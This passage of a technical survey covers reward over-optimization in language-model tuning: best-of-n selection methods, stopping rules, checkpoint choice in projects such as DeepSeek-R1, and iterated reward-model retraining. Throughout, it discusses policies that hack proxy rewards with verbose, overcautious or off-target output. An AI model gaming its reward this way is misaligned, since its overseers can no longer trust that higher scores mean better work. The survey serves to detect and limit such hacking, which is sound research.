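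Solving for a single zero makes sense only if the curve has a single turning point. Khalaf and colleagues give a theorem to this effect: as n grows, the expected gold reward either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. This is true if r(u) itself changes direction at most once. Integration by parts shows why:

dG/dn = ∫ r′(u) · u^n · (−log u) du

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the slopes of r, and a larger n shifts the weight toward the top percentiles. If r rises and then falls, the negative slopes at the top get more weight as n grows, so once the sum turns negative, it stays negative.

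Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded gold reward, but it does not hold for all of them. Adding 0.4·u^5000 to the example makes the very highest-scoring responses good again. The expected gold reward then peaks near n = 11, falls to 0.58 around n = 550 and climbs back to 0.77 at n = 10,000. A decline in quality therefore shows that a team has passed a peak, but there may be a higher one at an n too large for most teams to use.

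In the first of two experiments, the researchers generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and constructed a gold reward. The gold reward equaled the proxy score except among the top-scoring responses, where it fell as the proxy rose. HedgeTune found where the gold reward peaked. This confirms that the method solves its equation, but the researchers had built in the single turning point that it assumes.

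The other experiment used trained proxies. A larger reward model, AlpacaRM, served as the gold measure and labeled between 10,000 and 80,000 preference pairs, with 25% of the labels corrupted in some cases. The researchers trained 44-million-parameter proxies on these pairs and used them to score 12,600 responses for each of 800 prompts. In some runs, gold reward rose and then fell as n increased, so an intermediate n was best. In others, the proxy's scores conflicted with the gold measure from the start, and the best choice was to return a response without selection.

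HedgeTune's main drawback is that it needs gold scores, especially for the rare responses that the proxy scores highest. With 1,000 scored responses to a prompt, only about 10 lie above the 99th percentile, but at n = 100 they determine 63% of the estimate. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting the scores from an LLM judge or an expensive reward model, as a one-time calibration. If these scores overrate the same responses as the proxy does, r(u) will keep rising and the chosen n will be too large. HedgeTune also chooses a single n for all prompts, although the proxy may become misleading at a much smaller n on some prompts than on others.

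### Drawing the number of samples at random

Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which sets n to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. A team can then vary μ continuously instead of choosing a whole number for n. The method also comes closer than standard best-of-n to the ideal trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence.

The winner falls below percentile u only if every draw does, which has probability u·e^(−μ(1−u)). Differentiating gives the winner's density,

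(1 + μu) · e^(−μ(1−u))

The exponential factor has the same form as the solution of the KL-penalized objective, with percentiles in place of raw scores. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that, at the same expected percentile, the KL divergence of best-of-Poisson exceeds that of the exact solution by at most 0.007 nats.

A team could therefore use best-of-Poisson to preview how a policy would behave at different penalty strengths, without training a policy for each. But the preview applies to a reward measured in percentiles, so it doesn't directly give a value of β for raw scores. The method also over-optimizes if μ is too large, as best-of-n does if n is too large, and finding the right μ takes the same gold scores.

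### Stopping without gold scores

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, try to estimate the turning point from proxy scores alone. They consider problems with right and wrong answers, and suppose that the scores of each group follow a normal distribution. Right answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong ones have μ_w and σ_w. The highest of n normal draws lies roughly √(2·log n) standard deviations above the mean. If right answers score better on average but wrong ones vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at about

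n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

A small error in the estimated spreads greatly changes the number of samples this gives. With means one point apart and σ_c = 1, the number is about 23 if σ_w is 1.4, about 260 if it is 1.3, and more than 250,000 if it is 1.2.

During sampling, the method fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far and treats the group with the higher mean as the correct answers. It stops once the lower-mean group has the wider spread and the number of samples has reached the estimated n*. It always draws at least 32 samples because the approximation is poor for small n. Unlike HedgeTune, it can set a different n for each prompt.

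Yano and colleagues tested early stopping on mathematics and programming problems, using 2,878 combinations of problem and model with 10,000 responses for each. They focused on a reward model that was especially prone to over-optimization. Early stopping gave higher accuracy than ordinary best-of-n and used far fewer samples in cases where accuracy fell at large n, but it did not improve accuracy where accuracy kept rising.

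The method uses no gold scores. It assumes instead that the higher-scoring group is the right one, which only gold scores could check. It also does not address a peak below 32 samples, such as the one at 11 in the example above. Yano and colleagues leave open-ended tasks, where answers are not simply right or wrong, to future work.

### Soft best-of-n

Other methods change how the system picks from a large pool. In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), the system draws n responses and, instead of always returning the top scorer, returns response i with probability proportional to exp(r_i/T), where r_i is its proxy score and T is a temperature. As T approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. At a very high T, the system picks nearly uniformly at random, which is close to sampling once from the reference policy.

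With T fixed, raising n no longer pushes the system toward ever higher scores. The output instead converges to the solution of the KL-penalized objective with a KL coefficient equal to T. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of that solution from soft best-of-n is at most

(1/n) · sinh²( 1/(2T) )

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. At T = 0.5 this guarantees a gap below 0.1 nats with 14 samples, but at T = 0.1 the guarantee takes about 55,000. A low temperature gives great weight to responses that a small pool may not contain. The bound covers the worst case, and fewer samples are enough when high scores are common.

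In the earlier example, soft selection on percentiles does best at about T = 0.08. At that temperature, its expected gold reward is about 0.82 at n = 1,000, where ordinary best-of-n has fallen to 0.52. Best-of-11 reaches 0.83 with far fewer samples. In this case, soft selection protects against choosing too large an n but does not improve on a well-chosen n.

Soft selection can do better than best-of-n when the pool size n is fixed. In Khalaf and colleagues' constructed experiment, where the proxy misled only in the top 5% of responses, soft selection at the best temperature T gave about 10% more gold reward than best-of-n from around n = 50. HedgeTune finds this temperature by locating the point where gold reward and proxy percentile have zero covariance among the responses the sampler returns. Beyond that point, favoring higher proxy scores more strongly no longer raises gold reward. Choosing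 T therefore requires gold scores, just as choosing n does, and the team still has to choose an n large enough for that T.

### Coverage and pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the rise and fall of best-of-n through coverage, which measures how readily the reference policy produces good responses. Let π* be a policy that gives good responses. Its coverage coefficient is

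C = E[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ], with y drawn from π*

If π* always gives one particular response and the reference policy gives it one time in 100, then C = 100. A larger C means worse coverage, so a system needs more samples to find a good response.

A reward model can also make large errors on rare responses while its average error stays small. Suppose its mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is ε², with ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A response that appears once in 100 samples could be overrated by 0.5 without exceeding that average, because 0.5²/100 = 0.05². Huang and colleagues prove that, because of such errors, every selection method in some cases falls short of π* by at least a quarter of √(C·ε²), however many samples it draws.

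Best-of-n needs enough samples to find good responses, but more samples also include more of the rare responses that the reward model badly overrates. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n with the ideal n is as good as any method if the ratio π*/π_ref is small for every response. If the ratio is small only on average, which is more realistic, best-of-n loses that guarantee. Past a critical n, the quality of its responses declines.

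The alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, penalizes the chi-squared divergence by accepting or rejecting sampled responses. With this penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by an amount that grows in proportion to its score above some threshold, whereas with a KL penalty the multiplier grows exponentially. When scores are bounded, the proportional rule caps the multiplier, which limits how much probability a badly overrated response can gain.

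Huang and colleagues prove that this method's quality does not decline as n grows. In their tests on GSM8K, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell, while their method's accuracy kept rising or leveled off. A team can then choose n by how much compute it has. It still has to set the strength of the penalty, which determines where the optimization stops, and too strong a penalty wastes extra samples.

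### Penalizing unusual responses

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that the earlier method is too conservative because it restrains every departure from the reference policy equally. Their method, caution, penalizes individual responses that appear out of distribution for the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the policy. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, and the method lowers each response's score in proportion to the prediction error.

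They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The table gives accuracy at n = 512, with each method's best accuracy at any n in brackets. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Test | Reward model only | Reward model with caution | Caution only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% (79.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) | 80.3% (81.3%) |
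| MATH-500 | 8.5% (11.5%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% (17.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and also raised the peak. The last column shows the results of ignoring the reward model's score and picking the response with the most predictable features. This method did almost as well as caution on GSM8K and better on the other two tests, for which Yu and colleagues had not retrained the network. On those two tests, the reward model's score made selection worse, and much of caution's benefit came from outweighing that score. A stronger reward model would be a harder test of caution.

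The penalty's weight still needs tuning. In a separate sweep on GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2, 76.0% with 0.4, 80.2% with 0.6 and 81.0% with 0.8. A weight of 1, which leaves out the reward model, gave 79.8%. Weights from 0.6 to 1 are fairly safe on this task, but the results on the other two tests suggest that the best weight depends on how reliable the reward model is. To find it, a team needs problems with known answers or some other held-out measure. The team also has to choose the responses for training the network, since these define what counts as ordinary.

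### Soft selection in robot control

The same trade-offs appear outside text. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short action sequences, a physics simulator predicted the outcome of each, and the system chose the sequence with the highest score for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately added errors to the simulator used for scoring. Because the score came from hand-written rules, these errors are better controlled than those of a learned reward model, but they may not resemble them.

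Across 60 task cases, choosing among 75 proposals with an accurate simulator raised the share of episodes completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut the share with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With a faulty simulator, safe completion averaged 47.0% and safety violations averaged 9.1%. Performance worsened in some groups of tasks as n grew, though the researchers picked out these groups after seeing the results. In one group, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75.

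They then kept n at 75 and tried soft selection at four temperatures, each measured relative to the typical spread of scores. The table shows the setting they highlight for each kind of error.

| Simulator error | Temperature | Safe completion, top scorer → soft | Violations, top scorer → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 1/16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 1/8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
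| Noise in object positions | 1/2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

No single temperature was best for both safe completion and violations under every kind of error. The highlighted temperatures differ by a factor of eight, and a team deploying a robot would rarely know which error its simulator has. The gains are also uncertain. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so a rise of 4.3 points is only about one and a half standard errors if the episodes are independent. Picking the best of several temperatures also exaggerates the gain.

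Filtering out proposals that the simulator predicts to be unsafe does not solve the problem either. Khattar and colleagues applied such a filter to saved decisions from the runs with noisy object positions. The number of decisions in which the chosen action was predicted to be safe but broke a safety rule rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. A larger pool gave the faulty simulator more chances to misclassify a dangerous action as safe, and no rule based only on its predictions could have caught those cases.

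## Deciding how many steps to train and which checkpoint to keep

With best-of-n, a team sets the amount of optimization before it draws any responses. In reinforcement learning, optimization builds up with every step, so the team has to decide when to stop and which checkpoint to keep. If it saves checkpoints often, training past the point where quality peaks wastes compute but need not harm the released model, because the team can release an earlier checkpoint.

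### What to watch during a run

Training reward can't show when quality peaks, because it usually keeps rising afterward. It is still worth plotting, since a stall may mean a broken run and a sudden jump may mean that the policy has found an exploit. Only a held-out measure of quality gives direct evidence of a peak. Teams also watch KL divergence, response length and the responses themselves, which are easier to monitor than a held-out measure but harder to interpret.

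No single KL value works as a stopping point. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports that gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats in the first round of training, about twice the KL at which Ono and colleagues' Pythia policy peaked. KL is more useful for comparing runs that share a task, a reward model and a typical response length.

Growing length is a common warning sign, because many reward models favor long answers, but it can also be harmless. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that while a team at Amazon was training an open model to search the web, the average number of tool calls per question fell and then climbed again. Padding could have produced the same average, but records of individual attempts showed that the climb came from long searches that were succeeding more often. Attempts with more than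 45 calls rose from 49 to 133, and the share of them that earned a high reward rose from 24% to 43%.

Reading samples can reveal problems that scores don't measure. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its model mixed English and Chinese in its written reasoning. In a test on a smaller model, the mixing grew worse as training went on. Adding a reward for staying in one language stopped the mixing, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. A team choosing on benchmarks alone would have kept the model trained without that reward, even though its reasoning was harder to read.

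### DeepSeek-R1's 400 steps of preference reward

DeepSeek trained its R1 model with two stages of reinforcement learning. The second stage lasted 1,700 steps. For the first 1,300, the rewards came from rules, such as checks on mathematical answers and code. DeepSeek added general instructions and rewards from learned preference models only in the last 400 steps because, it says, more steps with the preference reward "may lead to reward hacking".

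Two reward models supplied those scores. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses compared by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. It had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair four times with the responses in random order, dropped pairs with a small difference in score, and balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses. It trained the safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled safe or unsafe. Despite the precautions against length and order bias, the helpfulness reward was not safe to optimize for long.

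The evidence is in supplementary section B.5 and its plot, Figure 6. When DeepSeek trained with the helpfulness model, the reward trended upward while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems, declined. DeepSeek doesn't give values for either curve in the text, or the step at which they separated. It also doesn't compare different lengths for the preference phase, so outsiders can't tell whether 400 steps was close to the best choice or just short enough to avoid visible damage.

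Codeforces was a good warning sign partly because its errors have little in common with those of a helpfulness model. However, it measures a skill that the preference reward was not meant to improve. A fall in coding scores shows that training harmed coding ability, but helpfulness could have peaked earlier or still have been rising.

The results for the whole stage are consistent with a sensible stopping point, though they don't establish one.

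| Measure | Before the second stage | After it |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, LLM judge) | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Arena-Hard (difficult open-ended prompts, LLM judge) | 75.6% | 92.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 78.1% | 79.8% |

The preference phase could have done harm even though the Codeforces rating rose. The first 1,300 steps trained the model on coding problems, and the gains from those steps could outweigh a loss in the last 400.

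The step count probably limited optimization more than the KL penalty did. DeepSeek set the KL coefficient to 0.001 in the first stage and replaced the reference policy with the current policy every 400 steps. It reports keeping most settings for the second stage. If it kept these two, the reference changed at step 1,200, before the preference phase, and again at step 1,600, near the end of that phase. The penalty would never have measured the policy's total drift.

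DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling model trained only on rule-based rewards, ran for 10,400 steps with the same KL coefficient and replacement schedule. DeepSeek therefore allowed about 26 times as many steps with rewards it trusted as with the preference models. Practitioners can set a different step budget for each reward within one run by choosing when each kind of prompt enters the data.

### Rufus-Air's iteration 29

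Chang and colleagues order their training stages by how easily a policy could exploit the reward. Reasoning and coding, which have checkable rewards, come early, and tuning against a learned reward model comes last. This shortens the time the policy spends optimizing the least reliable reward. Although instruction-following training uses an LLM judge, it runs before some stages with programmatic checks because the team thought the judge left little room for exploitation and saw no serious hacking in that stage.

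For the last stage, Chang and colleagues used an open 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork project and subtracted a penalty for overlong responses. Every five steps, they scored the policy's responses to prompts from Arena-Hard v2, which were not in the training set. They state that these scores use the same Skywork reward as training. The scores can therefore show whether the policy's improvement carries over to new prompts, but not whether higher scores still mean better responses.

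The released model is the checkpoint from iteration 29. The description of this training stage marks that iteration on the training curves but gives no rule for choosing it and doesn't report a KL coefficient. Someone repeating the recipe with another reward model therefore wouldn't know how to find the equivalent checkpoint.

Separate evaluations suggest that the checkpoint was reasonable. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the win rate on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 83.1% to 89.1% for hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% for creative writing. The reported scores on mathematics and instruction following moved by at most 1.3 points. The creative writing win rate was still 7 points below that of another company's tuned version of the same base model, so more training may have brought further gains. If the team chose iteration 29 using the Arena-Hard curve, the reported win rates on the same prompts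 are also slightly inflated.

The choice of prompts also mattered. Chang and colleagues tried prompts from three public datasets. Training on unfiltered prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data degraded coding and instruction following, and they filtered out broken examples to address this. With HelpSteer3, a more varied set, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, because the reward model could not score those prompts reliably.

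Neither project's step count transfers directly to another project, because a "step" means different things in different projects. In the table, I assume that DeepSeek kept the first stage's batch size and learning rate.

| | DeepSeek-R1, preference phase | Rufus-Air, final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reported length | 400 steps | 29 iterations |
| Responses per step or iteration | 512 | 3,840 |
| Updates to the policy | 400 | About 58 |
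| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total responses | About 205,000, some scored by rules | About 111,000 |

The DeepSeek phase was 14 times longer by reported length but less than twice as long by number of responses. A paper that gives only the number of steps omits most of what another team would need.

### When the measures disagree

Olmo 3 chose a checkpoint with better reasoning scores over the ones that chat judges preferred. This is defensible for a reasoning model, but for a general assistant the same preference could favor a checkpoint that explains its solutions badly, even if it solves problems well.

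No single held-out measure is enough to choose a checkpoint, because the measures describe different qualities. It helps if the team decides before the run which scores it wants to raise and how far it will let the others fall, because afterwards it can easily pick whichever measure favors a checkpoint it already likes.

Scores also vary between neighboring checkpoints. Since those models are nearly identical, a team can average each checkpoint's score with the scores of the checkpoints on either side. If the errors are independent and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the average of three has a standard error of about 1.2. Averaging makes the team less likely to choose a checkpoint that scored well by chance, but it also flattens a very sharp peak.

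### Stopping after two falls in a row

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes an automatic stopping rule for computing platforms that run many customers' training jobs. The system evaluates each job at regular intervals. If the score falls twice in a row, it stops the job, keeps the best checkpoint and gives the processors to another job.

The reported precision is 98.3%, meaning that 98.3% of the jobs the rule stopped were over-optimizing. The rule stopped 99.3% of the over-optimizing jobs and 1.5% of the healthy ones. All these numbers come from a simulator with invented training curves. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then dropped. In the other 40%, it rose throughout, apart from noise.

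In the same simulator, a rule that stopped every RLHF job at a fixed point caught all the over-optimizing jobs but cut short 65% of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped jobs when the training loss leveled off caught only 38% of the over-optimizing jobs. The 38% figure is weak evidence about real training, because Zhang and colleagues designed the loss to level off at about the same time in healthy and over-optimizing jobs.

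The rule was much less reliable when the evaluation was noisier. With a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly what a 100-question test gives when the model answers half the questions correctly, precision was 91% and the rule caught 89% of the bad runs. At 0.12, these figures fell to 81% and 70%. The rule also saved less compute when evaluations were further apart. Testing every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned compute, every 15% saved 10%, and every 30% saved less than 1%, because two falls took too long to appear.

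The simulator leaves out runs whose quality has leveled off, which are common. If the true quality is constant and the errors are independent, any three scores in a row have a one-in-six chance of arriving in descending order. The chance that this happens at least once in six evaluations is about 51%, so the rule would stop about half of these runs by chance. Stopping does little harm if a run would not have improved further, but some runs improve again after a pause.

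The rule also compares each score only with the one before it, so it may miss a long decline in which small rebounds prevent two falls in a row. A team could avoid both problems by comparing scores with the best smoothed score so far and stopping only when the gap is larger than noise would explain. Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is a test on records of real training runs.

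### Looking for outliers inside the reward model

Another approach tries to detect over-optimization from the reward model's internal representation of each response, without a gold score. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model, InfoRM, that compresses each response into a short list of numbers. Training favors lists that predict human preferences and carry little other information. They found that responses showing signs of reward hacking lay far from the starting policy's responses in this compressed space, while normal responses from the tuned policy stayed close to them.

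For a response with representation s, they compute

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Here μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the starting policy's representations. D is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a response's representation is from the mean, relative to the spread in each direction. If the starting policy's representations follow a multivariate normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution. Each distance then has a p-value, which is the chance that the starting policy would produce a response at least that far from the mean.

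The method flags a response if its p-value is below 0.01. If the representation had only two numbers, this would mean a distance of more than about 3.0. The warning statistic is the share of responses flagged. It should start at about 1%, because the threshold is set to flag 1% of normal responses. In Miao and colleagues' runs that trained against a standard reward model, the share stayed low early on and then rose sharply.

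The researchers recommend using the statistic to tune settings and to decide when to stop training early. The 0.01 threshold applies to single responses, however, so a team still has to decide what share of responses must be flagged before it stops a run. A large distance shows only that a response is unusual, and a policy that learned something new and useful might produce unusual responses too. In a standard reward model's representation, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacking, so a team can't apply the test to whatever reward model it already has.

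The evidence that outliers are hacked responses comes from GPT-4, which labeled responses as hacked if they were overcautious, off target, or verbose and repetitive. Miao and colleagues found the pattern with four base models and 15 datasets, but the detector might still miss kinds of exploitation that are not on GPT-4's list.

They also turned the distance into a penalty that replaces the KL penalty during training. Their published win rates against the KL penalty are for this distance penalty and don't measure how well the stopping rule works. With InfoRM as the reward and ties counted as half a win, the distance penalty won 67% to 73% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts, depending on the base model, but only 52% to 53% on harmlessness prompts. GPT-4 again judged the comparisons.

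### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule for environments with a finite number of states and actions that provably ends training before the true reward begins to fall. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The expected reward is then a weighted sum of those frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in which the frequencies should move.

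Let θ be the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward. Training starts by moving the policy in the proxy's direction. Sooner or later it reaches a limit, because no frequency can fall below zero, and has to turn. Let φ be the angle between the policy's direction of movement and the proxy's. It grows with each turn. The angle between the movement and the true reward is at most φ + θ, so the true reward must be rising as long as

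φ + θ < 90°

The rule is to stop training once φ reaches 90° − θ. It requires an upper bound on θ but no other knowledge of the true reward.

This caution can forfeit a lot of reward. Suppose θ is at most 30° and a turn brings φ to 60°, so the rule stops the run. In the worst case, moving further in the new direction would not have increased the true reward. But the true reward may lie on the same side of the proxy as the new direction, and only 30° from that direction. Each further unit of movement would then have earned 87% of the largest possible gain. The rule can't distinguish these cases, and a looser bound on θ makes it stop sooner.

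Teams training language models also lack the inputs the rule needs. For a single prompt with complete responses as the actions, the cosine of θ is the correlation between proxy and true scores over every possible response, each counted equally. Nearly all possible responses are gibberish that nobody has scored. A team could measure the correlation on ordinary responses, but that would probably give too small an angle, since reward models are less reliable on unusual text. For now, the rule is more useful for explaining why a peak exists than for finding one.

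### Whether a step limit can replace a KL penalty

There is an idealized kind of training in which a step limit and a KL penalty give exactly the same policies. Suppose each step multiplies the probability of every response by exp(η·r), where η is a small step size, and rescales the results. After k steps without a penalty, the policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( kη · r(x, y) )

This solves the penalized objective with β = 1/(kη). With η = 0.01, stopping after 1,000 steps matches a fully converged run at β = 0.1, and stopping after 2,000 matches β = 0.05. Choosing a checkpoint would then be the same as choosing β, but would take far less compute because one run would cover every value.

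Real training departs from the idealized update because it learns from sampled responses. Suppose two responses have equally high scores, and the reference policy gives one 9% of the time and the other 1%. The idealized update keeps their ratio at nine to one. Under plain policy-gradient training, the more common response appears in the samples nine times as often and gets reinforced more, so the ratio widens. The best policy under the penalized objective has the original nine-to-one ratio, so training with the penalty can restore it by getting close to that policy. Stopping at an early checkpoint limits the loss of variety but doesn't restore the variety already lost.

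The experimental evidence is mixed on whether a KL penalty and early stopping are interchangeable. Gao and colleagues' penalized runs followed the same curve of gold reward against KL as their unpenalized ones, which suggests that they are. In the staged runs in *Gradient Regularization*, however, schemes with the same theoretical endpoint gave different results. Ono and colleagues' best penalized run still passed its peak, so at practical values a penalty does not remove the need to choose a checkpoint.

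Miao and colleagues trained policies on a standard reward model, with and without a KL penalty, and compared each with a policy trained on InfoRM. The table shows the share of comparisons each standard policy won against the InfoRM policy, counting ties as half a win.

| Base model | Helpfulness, no penalty | Helpfulness, KL penalty | Harmlessness, no penalty | Harmlessness, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
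| Llama 2 7B | 28% | 23% | 22% | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 25% | 19% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 19% | 20% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 26% | 18% | 54% |

The penalty helped every model greatly on harmlessness prompts. On helpfulness prompts, it made the two Llama models worse and the other two slightly better. The unpenalized policies' win rates had declined late in training, so earlier checkpoints would probably have narrowed the gap on harmlessness. Because the table compares the penalty only with unrestrained training, it doesn't show whether the penalty would beat stopping at a well-chosen checkpoint.

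Different prompts seem to call for different amounts of optimization, so a single stopping point or a single penalty coefficient β is a compromise. The penalty still lets a policy move somewhat further on prompts where the gain in reward outweighs it, while a step limit ends training on all prompts at once. A team using a step limit can still train less on some prompts by introducing them late, as DeepSeek did.

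A fair test would compare the best checkpoint from an unpenalized run with the best from each of several penalized runs, using one held-out measure to choose the checkpoints and another to compare them. Until someone reports such a test at scale, it is safer to use both a penalty and checkpoint selection with a learned reward. The penalty limits the damage between evaluations, and saved checkpoints let the team return to an earlier policy if it set β too low.

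### Retraining the reward model between rounds

A team can collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and train the policy again, instead of stopping for good near the peak. Wolf and colleagues tested this over four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold measure. They tuned a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy against 70-million-parameter proxy reward models. In each round, they collected comparisons for 1,000 prompts and ran 6,000 PPO steps. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, low enough to allow heavy over-optimization.

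The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. Under Gao and colleagues' untested extension of their law, the peak gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the fourth should have added as much as the second. This result is a reason not to count on steady gains, although the experiment isn't a strict test of the formula because the most successful version restarted the policy each round and pooled the labels.

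Pooling all the comparisons collected so far worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Some of this advantage came from the larger dataset, which had grown to four times its original size by the last round. Fresh labels also helped on their own, since reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons did much better than the first-round model and avoided its collapse at high KL. The first-round model was a weak baseline, though, because Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

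Wolf and colleagues also tried to carry over earlier reward models by averaging their scores or their parameters. With the small proxies, neither method did much better than using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging scores performed nearly as well as pooling the data by the fourth round. Averaging scores avoids retraining on an ever larger dataset, but requires running several reward models during policy training.

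The most important choice for stopping was where each round began. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable. Continuing from the previous round's policy was the worst, because a policy that had over-optimized could not recover even with a better reward model, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that started from a blend of the previous policy's parameters and that policy's own starting point improved steadily on average, but the runs that had over-optimized most did not recover.

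A team that restarts each round can therefore tolerate training too long, because it uses the over-optimized policy only to generate responses for the next set of labels. A team that continues from the last policy has to stop each round before over-optimization makes the policy worse, or return to an earlier checkpoint before starting the next round.

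## Deriving a limit from the reward model's likely errors

Sweeps, calibration and checkpoint selection all find the limit by experiment, usually by optimizing past the peak and then identifying where it was. Calculating the limit before tuning would avoid that work. Several theories provide a way to do so, based on how much data the reward model was trained on, how large its errors are, or how often they are extreme. Each theory replaces a setting that a team would have to tune with another number, which helps only if the team can measure that number.

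### A divergence budget from the number of comparisons

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive the divergence budget K from M, the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data. They treat tuning as a selection problem. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random share p of these responses is relevant. The policy learns from the M comparisons and then picks a relevant response.

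Under these assumptions, no policy within the budget can raise the average gold reward by more than

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof derives two limits, and the smaller one applies. The first depends only on the budget. A reference policy chosen without information about the rewards gets the average reward, and a policy K nats away from it can get at most σ√(2K) more, even if it is chosen with full knowledge of the rewards. The second limit depends only on the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses and give no information about any other response, so the expected reward of any other response is the average. About 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to a typical prompt. Even if their exact rewards were known, a policy could do no better than choose the best one. The best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2·log m) above the mean, and here m is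 about 2pM.

Once K passes roughly log(pM), a larger budget no longer raises this ceiling. The researchers therefore advise setting K near log(pM) and warn that a budget growing faster than this risks over-optimization. However, their proof does not establish that risk, because it uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. With such a proxy, the gold reward levels off past the limit and never falls.

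The ceiling also doesn't show how much a policy can gain. To find out, the researchers pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once, which takes about M comparisons. If the labels contain no mistakes, this gives the full ranking. Only about p·√(2M) of the ranked responses are relevant to a typical prompt, so the achievable gain depends on log(p·√(2M)) instead of log(pM). The table shows both terms for M = 100,000, with the number of best-of-n samples at the same KL divergence.

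| Share of responses relevant (p) | log(pM), the advised budget | Equivalent n | log(p·√(2M)), from the achievable gain | Equivalent n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 nats | 270,000 | 6.1 nats | 1,200 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 nats | 27,000 | 3.8 nats | 120 |
| 0.01 | 6.9 nats | 2,700 | 1.5 nats | 11 |
| 0.001 | 4.6 nats | 270 | No guarantee | – |

With p = 0.01, a team could use the theory to justify 11 samples or 2,700. In this example, the ceiling and the achievable gain differ by a factor of about 2.25. The researchers describe them as within a factor of √2 of each other, but this is true only in the limit of very large M.

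The share p, which represents how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another, is also hard to estimate. The researchers call it a stylized measure and give no estimate. A team can't find it by counting responses, because a real reward model generalizes from wording and topic to responses it has never seen.

### What the experiments tested

The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold measure. They trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. Each prompt supplied 300 pairs, so larger datasets covered more prompts. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any n.

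This highest value grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest proxy, a curve of that form explained 99.2% of the variation across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. For the larger proxies, it explained 97% to 99%. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's preference, it still explained about 95% to 96%. The pattern also held when the researchers replaced best-of-n with an approximation of the KL-penalized solution.

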